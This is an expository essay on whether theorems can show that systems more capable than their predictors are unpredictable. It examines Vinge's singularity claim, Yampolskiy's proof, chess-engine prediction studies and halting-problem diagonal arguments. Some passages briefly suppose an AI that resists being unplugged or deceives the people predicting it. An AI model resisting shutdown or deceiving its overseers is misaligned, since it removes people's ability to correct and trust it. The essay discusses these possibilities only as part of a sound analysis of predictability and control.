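# Formal results on predicting systems more capable than their predictors

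## What Vinge claimed and what a theorem would have to show

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, which then drives further progress. The American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) gave the idea its best-known form. He also claimed that people living before the singularity cannot know what happens after it. Computer science has theorems about what one system can and cannot predict about another, and writers on artificial intelligence have cited several in support of this claim. They range from a one-paragraph proof by contradiction to results about undecidability, computing time and information. None has been accepted as decisive. Explaining why requires an exact version of the claim, which Vinge did not always supply, and some elementary theory of computation.

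### Vinge's argument

According to Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his first printed piece on the singularity was a January 1983 opinion column in the magazine *Omni*. He made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Natural selection, he argued, solves problems by trying out solutions in the world, and animals often adapt no faster than selection can work. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines of greater than human intelligence would run such simulations faster still, and would work on designing more intelligent machines, among other things. Vinge concluded that the result would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals.

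So far this argues only that change would be fast. To argue that it would also be unknowable, Vinge turned to his fellow science fiction writers, who extrapolate in detail for a living and felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place their unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. This is testimony about what a group of novelists found hard to write. Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event, and named the rise of humankind.

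In the essay, Vinge distinguished a mind that thinks faster than a human from one that thinks better. He wondered whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. He believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about better minds, though he found it hard to say precisely what made them different from faster ones. A theorem about computing speed would therefore cover only part of what he meant.

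Vinge's more famous comparison, with a goldfish, came later. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (More, 2024) reproduces his explanation, which he set in 1997. If Mark Twain were brought forward in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same treatment would remain "permanently clueless". In another interview, with the magazine Reason, his example was opera and a flatworm. These comparisons help only if the gap between a superhuman mind and a human is like the gap between a human and a goldfish, which is the point in dispute.

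The word "singularity" does not help much either. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained it by analogy with mathematics, where some regularity fails at a singularity, and with physics, where the rules change. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite. But a failure at one point need not extend to everything past it. For example, the function 1/x is undefined at x = 0 but defined for every x greater than 0.

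Vinge stated the claim about knowledge most bluntly in an interview with the journalist Kevin Kelly, published in *Wired* as *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995). He said he used the name "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". His 1993 essay is less strict. It includes several guesses about life after the singularity, such as minds that communicate at variable bandwidths and copy or merge pieces of themselves.

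### The 1998 exchange

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate ideas in the word "singularity": that progress would become extremely fast, that machines would surpass human intelligence, and that what followed would be unpredictable. He pointed out that the first two could happen without the third. He doubted the third, and stressed that it is a radical scepticism because it claims that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, not just that people have little of it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to steer the singularity in a good direction,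 since they would have no idea what present actions would lead to. Bostrom thought some features of that world could be predicted, including expansion into space.

Hanson held that human minds are general enough to understand much about more capable ones, and he begged Vinge to disavow the talk of an opaque wall and unknowable things. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" for many people who would otherwise think seriously about the future. He also noted that Vinge enjoyed speculating about what came after the singularity, and plainly did not believe it was unknowable.

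Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. He had only some points that gave him an intuition against it. He reduced his position to two propositions, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the "mild form" of his claim and thought it very credible. His intuition still supported what he called the strong version, but over five or ten years he had seen increasing merit in a level-headed view like Hanson's. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect, with extraordinarily good intuition at work underneath.

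Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would grant that it is hard to envision what our descendants will become after another billion years of improving their technology, but Vinge expected the same change within a few years. If Hanson is right, much of the difficulty comes from the amount of change, regardless of who or what brings it about, and a theorem about clever minds would not address that source of difficulty.

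The exchange leaves two distinct claims. The strong claim is that humans can neither predict nor understand what happens after a technological singularity. The weak claim is that progress driven by superhuman minds would be harder to understand than past progress, but still partly understandable.

Vinge kept moving between the weak and strong claims. His 2005 slides make the weak one, that what lies beyond the transition is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He leaned back towards the strong one in a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) republished in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. There he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people and repeated the goldfish comparison. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. He added that the point might be moot if humans became smarter along the way. The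 roboticist Hans Moravec had made this argument to him in 1982, saying that the transition would be smooth and quite intelligible to a participant, and that he intended to "ride that curve".

The confusion continued after the exchange. Yudkowsky (2007) counted three schools of thought about the singularity, including Event Horizon and Accelerating Change. Accelerating Change uses the same word for nearly the opposite view, that technology follows smooth curves and can therefore be forecast. The definition of the event horizon thesis on the discussion site LessWrong combines the claim that the results of superintelligence would be unpredictable in a way "qualitatively different" from those of other technologies with the claim that we cannot see beyond the singularity at all.

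As Hanson noted, the weak claim is hard to object to. It is also vague, because Vinge offered no measure of understandability for comparing one century's progress with another's. The strong claim has the form of a theorem because it asserts an impossibility.

### Moves, results, explanations and control

In 1993 Vinge wrote that programs played chess better than almost all humans. Today's engines beat every human, so they are a convenient small example of a system more capable than the people watching it.

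Suppose a spectator tries to predict each move a chess engine makes against a strong amateur. She will often succeed, since many positions have only one sensible move. But the engine will occasionally play a move she had not considered, so she cannot predict all of its moves through a whole game.

She can easily predict that the engine will win, and it does. She can also estimate its average score without considering any individual moves. Under the Elo formula, the usual way of converting a gap in chess ratings into expected results, a player rated 800 points above the opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1/1.01, or about 0.99 points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

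After a chess game, a good annotator can work out why a baffling move was played. For example, a rook sacrifice on move 20 may have opened a file that mattered on move 32. Explaining an event afterwards is usually easier than predicting it, because the annotator knows how the game continued and doesn't have to search through the alternatives. Explaining a move can still fail, because for some engine moves the only available explanation may be an enormous tree of variations, with no idea in it that a person could put into words.

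Prediction does not guarantee understanding, either. A spectator running the same program with the same settings on an identical computer could often know the engine's moves in advance without understanding any of them.

Control is also distinct from prediction. The amateur cannot predict the engine, but he can cut its thinking time, start it from a lost position or turn it off. Conversely, when the engine has a forced mate in three, he may foresee every line to the end and still be unable to avoid losing.

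Vinge's "unknowable" covers moves, results and explanations without distinguishing them. Control is a separate topic, though it often comes up here because people assume that nobody can control what they cannot predict. That is not true in general, since someone who cannot predict an engine's moves can still unplug it. If an engine could resist being unplugged, that power would make it hard to control, but a proof that its moves are unpredictable would not show that it has that power.

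### Algorithms, machines and undecidable questions

The theorems that people bring to Vinge's claim come mostly from the theory of computation, and they share a small stock of concepts.

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that someone could follow without judgement or insight. The British mathematician Alan Turing made this notion exact in 1936 with what is now called a Turing machine. The machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Based on the machine's current state and the symbol it reads, a rule determines which symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine halts when no rule applies. A Turing machine can carry out every procedure that anyone has recognised as an algorithm. Most computer scientists accept that it can carry out every possible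 algorithm, an assumption called the Church–Turing thesis.

Turing also described a universal machine, a single fixed machine U that reads a description of any machine M and an input x, then reproduces what M would do with that input, so U(M, x) = M(x). An ordinary computer is a universal machine apart from its limited memory. This matters for prediction because a weak computer with enough memory can run a more powerful computer's program. An old phone with enough storage would find the same chess move as a supercomputer running the same program to the same depth, but much later, perhaps years later. The capability gap is the difference in ability or computing resources between the system predicted and its predictor. Between two universal machines, it consists of differences in time, memory and the programs they have.

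A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single algorithm answers every instance correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, from a description of a machine M and an input x, whether M ever halts when started on x. No algorithm does this correctly in finite time for every M and x. The result goes back to Turing's 1936 paper, although later authors gave it its present wording.

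Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of instances, not of any single instance. For example, a short program could try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b and c and exponents n from 3 upwards, and halt if it finds a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This program halts if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and for more than 350 years nobody knew whether it was. Running the program would not have settled the question, because however long it ran without halting, it might still have found a solution later. In a 1995 paper, Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, which means that the program never halts. The halting problem remains undecidable even though the answer to this instance is known.

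Undecidability also depends on the endless tape. A machine with n bits of memory in total has at most 2ⁿ configurations. If it is deterministic, takes no outside input and has not halted after 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever. So an algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps, although this would take far too long in practice. For only 300 bits, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

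The halting theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that every method fails on some instances, but does not establish how common those instances are. An average-case result concerns performance over a stated probability distribution of instances, and can be very different. For example, the simplest version of quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order, needs 499,500 comparisons for a list of 1,000 items that is already in order, but averages about 11,000 over random orderings of the same list. The worst case alone is therefore a poor guide to how quicksort behaves on most lists. Similarly, a proof that some programs defeat a predictor is, by itself, a poor guide to how well it predicts the programs that people actually build.

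### Four questions for any theorem

Many impossibility theorems about prediction show that for every predictor, there is some system that it gets wrong. The strong claim instead requires that there are systems, namely the superhuman ones, that every human predictor gets wrong. This is false for a single yes-or-no question about a single system, because if one person answers "yes" and another "no", one of them is right. A defender of the strong claim can fairly reply that a lucky guess is not knowledge, but then the theorem has to be about justified prediction, which is much harder to formalise.

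Four questions help to measure how far any given result falls short of the strong claim:

1. Does it cover real finite systems?
2. Does it depend on a capability gap?
3. Does it rule out forecasts of outcomes, or only of exact actions?
4. Does it rule out understanding after the fact?

To prove the strong claim as worded, a single theorem would have to cover finite systems, depend on the capability gap, and rule out both forecasts of outcomes and later understanding. Combining theorems that each meet only some of these requirements would not be enough. For example, a result about finite machines that holds with or without a gap and a result about infinite machines that requires one do not together prove that the gap matters for finite machines.

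Humans and their computers are finite, so a theorem that relies on endless memory leaves them out until someone proves a finite counterpart.

The capability gap matters because the strong claim is specifically about superhuman minds. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem has no intelligence, yet for centuries mathematicians could not tell whether such a search would ever end. Obstacles of this kind are as old as mathematics, so they cannot explain why prediction should fail once machines become smarter than humans.

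If a theorem rules out only the prediction of exact actions, it may still be possible to predict outcomes, such as who will win a game. Much of what people want to know about a world with superhuman machines, starting with whether humans survive, is more like the result of a game than the next move.

Finally, the strong claim denies understanding as well as prediction. A program that has halted leaves a finite record of its steps, which a reader with enough time can check line by line, even if no one could have predicted that the program would halt. Checking the steps may not amount to understanding them, just as a chess annotator can sometimes follow every move of a game without understanding why it was played. But a theorem about prediction alone would still allow a future in which events keep surprising people, who later work out what happened.

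## The argument that predicting a smarter agent would make you as smart

If a chess spectator could name every move an engine was about to make, she could play those moves herself and do as well as the engine. She plays much worse than the engine, so she cannot name every move. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this reasoning into a one-paragraph proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. It is the most direct attempt to establish Vinge's claim as a theorem.

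### The proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. His proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
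4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument depends on what "accurately" means. If it means "every time", the proof shows only that each person will get at least one decision wrong, which few people would dispute. If it means "usually", step 3 fails, because someone who usually picks the same move as a grandmaster can still lose nearly every game to one.

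Yampolskiy intended the strict reading. He wrote that "unpredictability does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible", only that there is a limit on how well such analysis can do. He proposed measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what the system does. He suggested, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between predictor and system. That may be true, but it does not follow from the proof, which contains no quantities.

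His practical evidence came from programs that beat humans at games, including Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Its developers did not know what move it would play on each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win.

### Vinge's principle

Yudkowsky described the argument in 2007, before the proof existed, as the "strong claim" of the Event Horizon school. It holds that to know where Deep Blue would play, you must play at Deep Blue's level, and so the future after the creation of smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. This conclusion about the whole future does not follow from a premise about predicting a chess move.

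Vinge had encountered the problem when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account of the rejection opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, a now archived online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment.

Writers on AI alignment use the name "Vinge's principle" for the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the rule to "domains complicated enough that perfect play is not possible". As a result, an agent that designs its own successor in such a domain has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do.

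Tic-tac-toe is the usual exception. An adult can learn to play it perfectly, and a superintelligence could then play no better than she does. She may still fail to guess which square it will take first, because all nine openings lead to a draw if both sides play correctly, but she would have the same trouble with a nine-year-old. Failing to predict someone's move is therefore poor evidence that they are smarter than you. Yampolskiy quotes a similar point from Arbital, that an AI could surprise people by searching where they find it hard to search, while being less competent than they are overall.

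Whether a domain is complicated enough to count as "rich" depends on who is predicting. The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* gives two conditions. The space of strategies must be too large and irregular for the predictor to search it for all the best ones, and she must not be able to prove easily from the known rules that some event cannot happen. Chess on an ideal board meets only the first condition, because a spectator who cannot find the best move can still list every legal one. LessWrong's entry *logical game* therefore counts chess as rich only in the real world, where a player might bribe the opponent or rearrange the pieces.

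The Deep Blue example is therefore not enough to support the strong claim. It concerns choices from a known list, and nobody has such a list for a superintelligence acting in the world. A chess program's unpredictability, by contrast, is limited to its moves on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong program might play, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

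### Unsure of the move, sure of the result

By October 2008, Yudkowsky was arguing that someone can be uncertain about an agent's moves and still be confident about the outcome. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player cannot tell their moves apart and would make the same guess for both in any position. The belief affects only the predicted result, a win for Kasparov. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident enough of reaching the airport to get in the car.

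Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being less sure of a capable agent's exact actions and more sure of the outcome. The entry shows how odd this is with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you assign a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and expect RandomBlue to be a much weaker opponent.

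Suppose you gave some move a 2% chance and your opponent plays it. If the opponent is Deep Blue, you suspect that it saw something you missed, and you become more pessimistic about the game. If the opponent is RandomBlue, you assume that the random draw landed on a bad move, and you become more optimistic. So your beliefs about each move don't determine your beliefs about how the game will end. This is possible only because you lack the computing power to work out all the consequences of your beliefs.

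A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that people can also predict an outcome without predicting the path to it when no intelligence is involved. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, but everyone knows that it will end up in the hole. Another reader replied that the pinball's destination follows from the probabilities of its individual bounces, whereas the result of Kasparov's game does not follow from anyone's probabilities for his individual moves. To predict the result, you also have to know that he is trying to win. I think the reply is right, though it also exposes a weakness in the chess example, where the spectator knows from the rules what the player wants.

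### How often a predictor has to miss

The proof can be rebuilt to yield a number. A deterministic agent, one that always plays the same move in the same position, plays a fixed opponent in games where it makes at most T moves. Before each of the agent's moves, a predictor gives its best guess of that move. The predictor can also play the same opponent itself, using its guesses as its moves.

Let p_t be the probability that the predictor misses the agent's t-th move in games the agent plays. The average miss rate over T moves is e = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)/T.

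Now compare the agent's game with the predictor's game, giving the opponent the same random choices in both. If the predictor guesses every move correctly, the two games are identical. The probability of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is eT, whether or not the misses are independent of one another. So the games differ with probability at most eT. A chess result is worth between 0 and 1 point, which means that a different game can change the score by at most 1. If the agent's expected score is S_A and the predictor's is S_P, then

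S_A − S_P ≤ eT, and so e ≥ (S_A − S_P)/T.

This version covers real finite systems. It also depends on a capability gap, since the minimum miss rate it implies is zero when the two scores are equal. But that minimum is small even when the gap is large. An agent rated 800 Elo points above its opponent scores about 0.99, and a predictor exactly as good as that opponent scores 0.50. Over 40 moves, the minimum miss rate is (0.99 − 0.50)/40, or about 1.2%. The predictor could be right about 98.8% of the time, missing roughly one move every two games.

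| Agent's rating advantage | Agent's expected score | Forced misses per game | Forced miss rate over 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.6% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 1.2% |

Doubling the advantage from 800 to 1,600 points adds almost nothing to the minimum miss rate, because a score cannot exceed 1. An opponent halfway between the agent and the predictor gives a somewhat higher minimum, about 2.0% for an 800-point advantage. But whatever the opponent and however large the advantage, the argument cannot establish a minimum above one miss per game, or 2.5% over 40 moves. If a result depended on 400 decisions, that limit would fall to 0.25%. The argument therefore does not support the rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence.

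The true miss rate may be far higher than the minimum, but showing that requires further assumptions. For example, a predictor could guess every move correctly, except that once in about half its games it picks a move that allows immediate checkmate. It would be about 98.8% accurate and score about 0.50.

The chess example is an illustration and does not describe a particular engine. The same reasoning is standard in imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. There, a typical bound on how much worse the copy performs is eT², because each of the T steps can add a loss of up to 1, and one early mistake may lead the copy into situations where it does badly for the rest of the task. A chess game has a single result, so the bound is eT. Researchers in imitation learning use such bounds to show that a good copy cannot perform much worse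 than the expert. The argument here uses the same inequality to show that a player who performs much worse must be an imperfect copy.

The argument also depends on the agent being deterministic. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a capable opponent is to choose at random, and nobody, however smart, can reliably predict those choices. A commenter on the LessWrong post *more on predicting agents* pointed out that if being hard to predict were the measure of intelligence, nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator.

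### How often weaker programs do miss

Engineers already build chess programs that play the moves they predict a stronger player would make. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks to predict the moves of Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine that searches through possible continuations before it moves. The networks do no search, and one way to make them play is to use their top prediction. The largest network, with 191 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reached an estimated rating of 2,374 this way and solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles.

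Monroe and colleagues reported that the top guesses of much smaller networks, with 2.5 to 4 million parameters, matched Leela's post-search choice in 56.6% to 58.5% of 1.4 million test positions. Chess offers more than 30 legal moves per turn on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The best of the small networks did far better than chance, but at that rate it would miss about 17 moves in a 40-move game, whereas the argument from scores can never prove that more than one miss must occur.

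Much of that difference has nothing to do with ability. Monroe and colleagues note that even the best possible predictor would fall well short of 100% accuracy, because Leela's games against itself involve chance and some positions have several best moves. When two moves are equally good, a player can fail to predict which one Leela chose and still play just as well.

Monroe and colleagues' results for human players separate two reasons why a move can be hard to predict. They trained a model, Maia-3, on games from the website Lichess, and it correctly predicted 57.1% of the moves in a test set of 884,049 positions from fast games. *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate current predictor of human moves. For players of low and intermediate skill, accuracy seemed to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players are easy to model but inconsistent, so a better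 model gains little. Strong players are more consistent but more sophisticated, and making the model larger improved its predictions several times as much for them as for weak players.

This gives some support to Vinge's principle, since a predictor's capacity matters more when the player is better. It also shows that a stronger player can be more predictable. A beginner may play almost anything, while a master usually chooses from the smaller set of good moves.

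The same networks also predicted the result of each game (win, draw or loss). The best small network trained on Leela's games predicted the result correctly for 89.0% of positions and the move for 58.5%. A small network trained on human games predicted the result correctly for 62.8% and the move for 55.4%. So Leela's moves were about as hard to predict as a human's, but the results of its games were much easier to predict. This is the pattern one would expect from Vingean uncertainty, though the comparison is rough because there are only three possible results and some positions come late in a game that one side has already won.

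### What the proof takes for granted

A superintelligence can be smarter than people overall without being smarter at everything. It is no better than an adult at tic-tac-toe, for example. Suppose someone could predict all of its chess moves but none of its medical decisions. She would match it at chess and remain a poor doctor, which is consistent with its being smarter than her overall. The proof shows at most that her predictions must fail somewhere. Showing that they fail in a domain people care about, such as whether the system will deceive them, would require showing that the system is more capable than she is in that domain.

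Step 2 of the proof also assumes that the person can predict as fast as the superintelligence decides. A reader of Arbital's entry objected that anyone could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who took a minute over each position would need some 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations, but the prediction would be correct. The entry restricts the example to prediction "without machine aid". If a time limit is also added, the argument becomes one about computing time, on which complexity theory has more exact results.

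An agent that could make the same decisions as a smarter one may still not be as smart, because it may not choose to make them. A commenter on *more on predicting agents* imagined Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict what the other will do, but thinks their own way is better. If Alice's strategy is superior, Bob can predict it perfectly and still do worse, because he never adopts it. Similarly, a person who correctly predicted a superintelligence's plan might well dismiss it as a blunder. The chess calculation avoids this problem by assuming that the predictor always plays its guesses.

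Yampolskiy's four-step proof is compatible with any forecast about who wins, because it does not concern outcomes. It also does not rule out that people could understand a superintelligence's decisions after the fact, just as many students can follow a mathematical proof that they could never have found.

### Attempts to strengthen it

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorted dozens of impossibility results by whether anyone has proved them and by what makes the task impossible. They marked the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proven but "not rigorous", and added the query "definition of superhuman?" Although one of them wrote the original proof, they concede in their discussion that it depends on an unstated definition and does not rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. They ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would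 be enough.

The result is classified under "induction", which covers limits on what anyone can infer from finite experience, and grouped with results about systems that learn from data. This is odd because the original proof doesn't depend on the data being limited. If a person could predict a superintelligence perfectly, that would contradict the definition of superintelligence, whether the person had watched it for a day or forever.

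Writers on LessWrong have tried to supply the missing definition in terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They argue that an agent needs a good model of a complex environment to earn high rewards in it, so a more intelligent agent has a better model. Anyone predicting the agent's actions has to capture that model, which a less intelligent predictor cannot do because its own model is worse by definition. They conclude that prediction becomes steadily harder as the agent improves, and impossible once it is far enough ahead. They consider the reply that the predictor's model might make up for being worse by being simpler or faster, but think this implausible in practice, because training also pushes intelligent agents towards efficiency.

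This is an improvement because it replaces "smarter" with something measurable. But a model that is worse overall can be better on a particular question. A navigation program models traffic far better than a passenger does, yet a passenger who takes the same trip every morning may know that it will choose the ring road. She only has to model the program's choice on that trip, which is much easier than modelling the traffic.

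A toy example in *more on predicting agents* avoids this problem by specifying exactly what the predictor can represent. The agent's action is a polynomial function of its input, and the predictor can use only polynomials up to some degree. If that degree is lower than the agent's, the predictor will mostly be wrong, but its errors can be small. Suppose the agent's rule is x² + 0.01x³, for inputs between 0 and 1, and the predictor is limited to degree 2. If it guesses x², it is wrong for every input except 0 but never by more than 0.01, so whether it has failed depends on what the prediction is for.

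Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tried to extend the argument from actions to outcomes in an essay for an AI contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They agree that safety requires predicting only whether a system's results will fall within some target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives, rather than predicting its every output. They suspect that even this is impossible for a highly intelligent system, based on what they call the self-prediction argument. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it has deliberated. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether the system's behaviour would stay within the target set, the system could apply that procedure to itself. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption, so no such procedure exists.

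They admit that they cannot derive the assumption from first principles, but they defend it as intuitively plausible. Even if it is true, someone can know something about the result of a deliberation without knowing the result itself. One of their examples is a choice between pasta and ratatouille for dinner. A diner who has not decided does not know which she will order, but she is quite sure that she will not attack the waiter. A procedure for predicting safety would only need to supply knowledge of this second kind, and she could apply it to herself without learning what she will eat.

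## Agents that can defy a prediction about themselves

The diner choosing between pasta and ratatouille can also defy a friend who predicts her order. If he tells her she will have one dish, she orders the other. She can do this even if he knows her tastes perfectly and she is no smarter than he is, as long as she hears the prediction before she orders and wants to prove it wrong.

Several theorems about the limits of prediction rely on an agent that can defy a prediction about itself. Yampolskiy's proof assumed a predictor less intelligent than the agent, but this kind of agent can defeat any predictor, even a more intelligent one. The theorems are therefore very general, but they are also weak evidence that superintelligence in particular would be unpredictable.

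### A device that does the opposite

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) expressed it algebraically in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. A predictor must print a number P, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time. An agent later sees P and always outputs the other number, A = 1 − P. The prediction is correct if P = A, but that would require P = 1 − P, which is false for both 0 and 1.

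An agent does not need a mind to defy a prediction about itself. An inverter, the electronic component that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, can defy a prediction of its output if it receives that prediction as input. More knowledge or computing power would not help the predictor.

The paradox limits what a predictor can announce to the agent, but the predictor may still be able to compute exactly what the agent will do. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. The agent will then output 1, and as Rummens and Cuypers point out, everyone can work this out in advance, including the predictor. But the predictor can't print 1, because the agent would then output 0.

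An agent's reaction to an announced prediction P can be described by a function f, and the announcement is correct if f(P) = P. With two options, 0 and 1, there are four such functions: obey the prediction, defy it, always output 0 and always output 1. Only defiance leaves the predictor without a correct announcement. With n options, the share of functions that allow no correct announcement is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 25% for two options, 35% for ten and never more than 37%. This suggests that most cases are solvable, whereas Rummens and Cuypers thought that solvable cases were the exception. Real agents do not pick their reactions at random, but the count still shows that reacting to a prediction is not enough to defeat it.

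A published forecast may still be correct when voters partly defy it. Suppose that publishing a forecast of p% of the vote for a candidate leads to an actual vote of (70 − 0.4p)%, so that every extra point in the forecast lowers her vote by 0.4 points. A pollster who publishes 50% will be right.

### The proof that the halting problem is undecidable

The same trick proves that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose that someone has written an algorithm, H, that solves it. Given the text of any program p and an input x, it always finishes, and it correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever". Now write a program D that takes the text of a program p and does the following:

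1. Run H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers "halts", loop forever.
3. If H answers "runs forever", stop.

A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts.

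This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds an object to differ from every entry on a list. The list here is a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's text. D does the opposite of what is recorded in row 1, column 1, then row 2, column 2, and so on down the diagonal, so it differs from every row in at least one place. But if H existed, D would be a program with its own row in the table, which is a contradiction.

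Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, applied the construction to agents that choose between 0 and 1. Their contrary agent runs the predictor on itself and outputs the opposite of the prediction. This diagonal argument shows that any predictor that always gives an answer is wrong about some agent that always makes a choice. They also offered a shortcut, which applies the predictor to a program that outputs 0 if some machine M halts and 1 if it does not. The shortcut fails because the program could output 1 only after establishing that M never halts, but the diagonal argument doesn't need it.

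Undecidability does not seem to explain the whole paradox, since the inverter has only two possible inputs and anyone can list what it does with each. The inverter only has to receive the prediction, whereas a program like D has to run the predictor inside itself, so it needs at least as much computing time as the predictor. The physicist Seth Lloyd's version of the argument, which adds a time limit, therefore belongs with the theorems on computing time.

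### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Philosophers came to the paradox while studying free will. They wanted to know whether someone inside a deterministic universe, in which the present state and the laws of nature fix the future, could predict everything that happens in it.

In 1950 Karl Popper gave three arguments that a predictor cannot fully predict its own future. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of them amount to the claim that a machine cannot hold a complete description of itself, including the act of describing itself. The third uses Gödel's incompleteness result that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to answer such a question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a computer that prints an error message whenever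 it is given a mathematical question, and that this output would be easy to predict. They add that Popper himself seems to have admitted his arguments were not fully convincing.

From 1960 the British physicist Donald MacKay argued that a person's choice is "logically indeterminate" until they make it, even if their brain is deterministic. If you came to believe a scientist's correct forecast of your choice, your brain would be in a different state and the forecast might no longer hold. MacKay therefore counted a prediction as true only if it would remain true whether or not the person learned of it or believed it. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth highly implausible, because it would leave no statement about future human actions either true or false. "She will order the pasta if nobody talks to her" can be true even though telling her would change her mind.

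In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven described an agent that can defy a prediction without being told what it is. The agent has the same information and predictive ability as the predictor, so it works out the prediction for itself and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or no prediction.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the predictor and the agent cannot both have the time they need. Suppose each must calculate for at least a minute longer than the other to reproduce the other's calculation. If the predictor has the extra minute, the agent runs out of time and must act without knowing which prediction to defy, and the predictor can foresee what it will do. If the agent has the extra minute, the predictor has not finished its calculation.

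Rummens and Cuypers reject Lewis and Richardson's explanation. They require the predictor to print its answer at a fixed time before the agent acts, so the agent always has time to respond. This settles the case where the prediction is announced, because the agent only has to reverse a digit, which takes almost no time. But Scriven's agent has to recompute the prediction. An early deadline for the predictor gives the agent more time than the predictor had, so Lewis and Richardson seem to be right about Scriven's own version.

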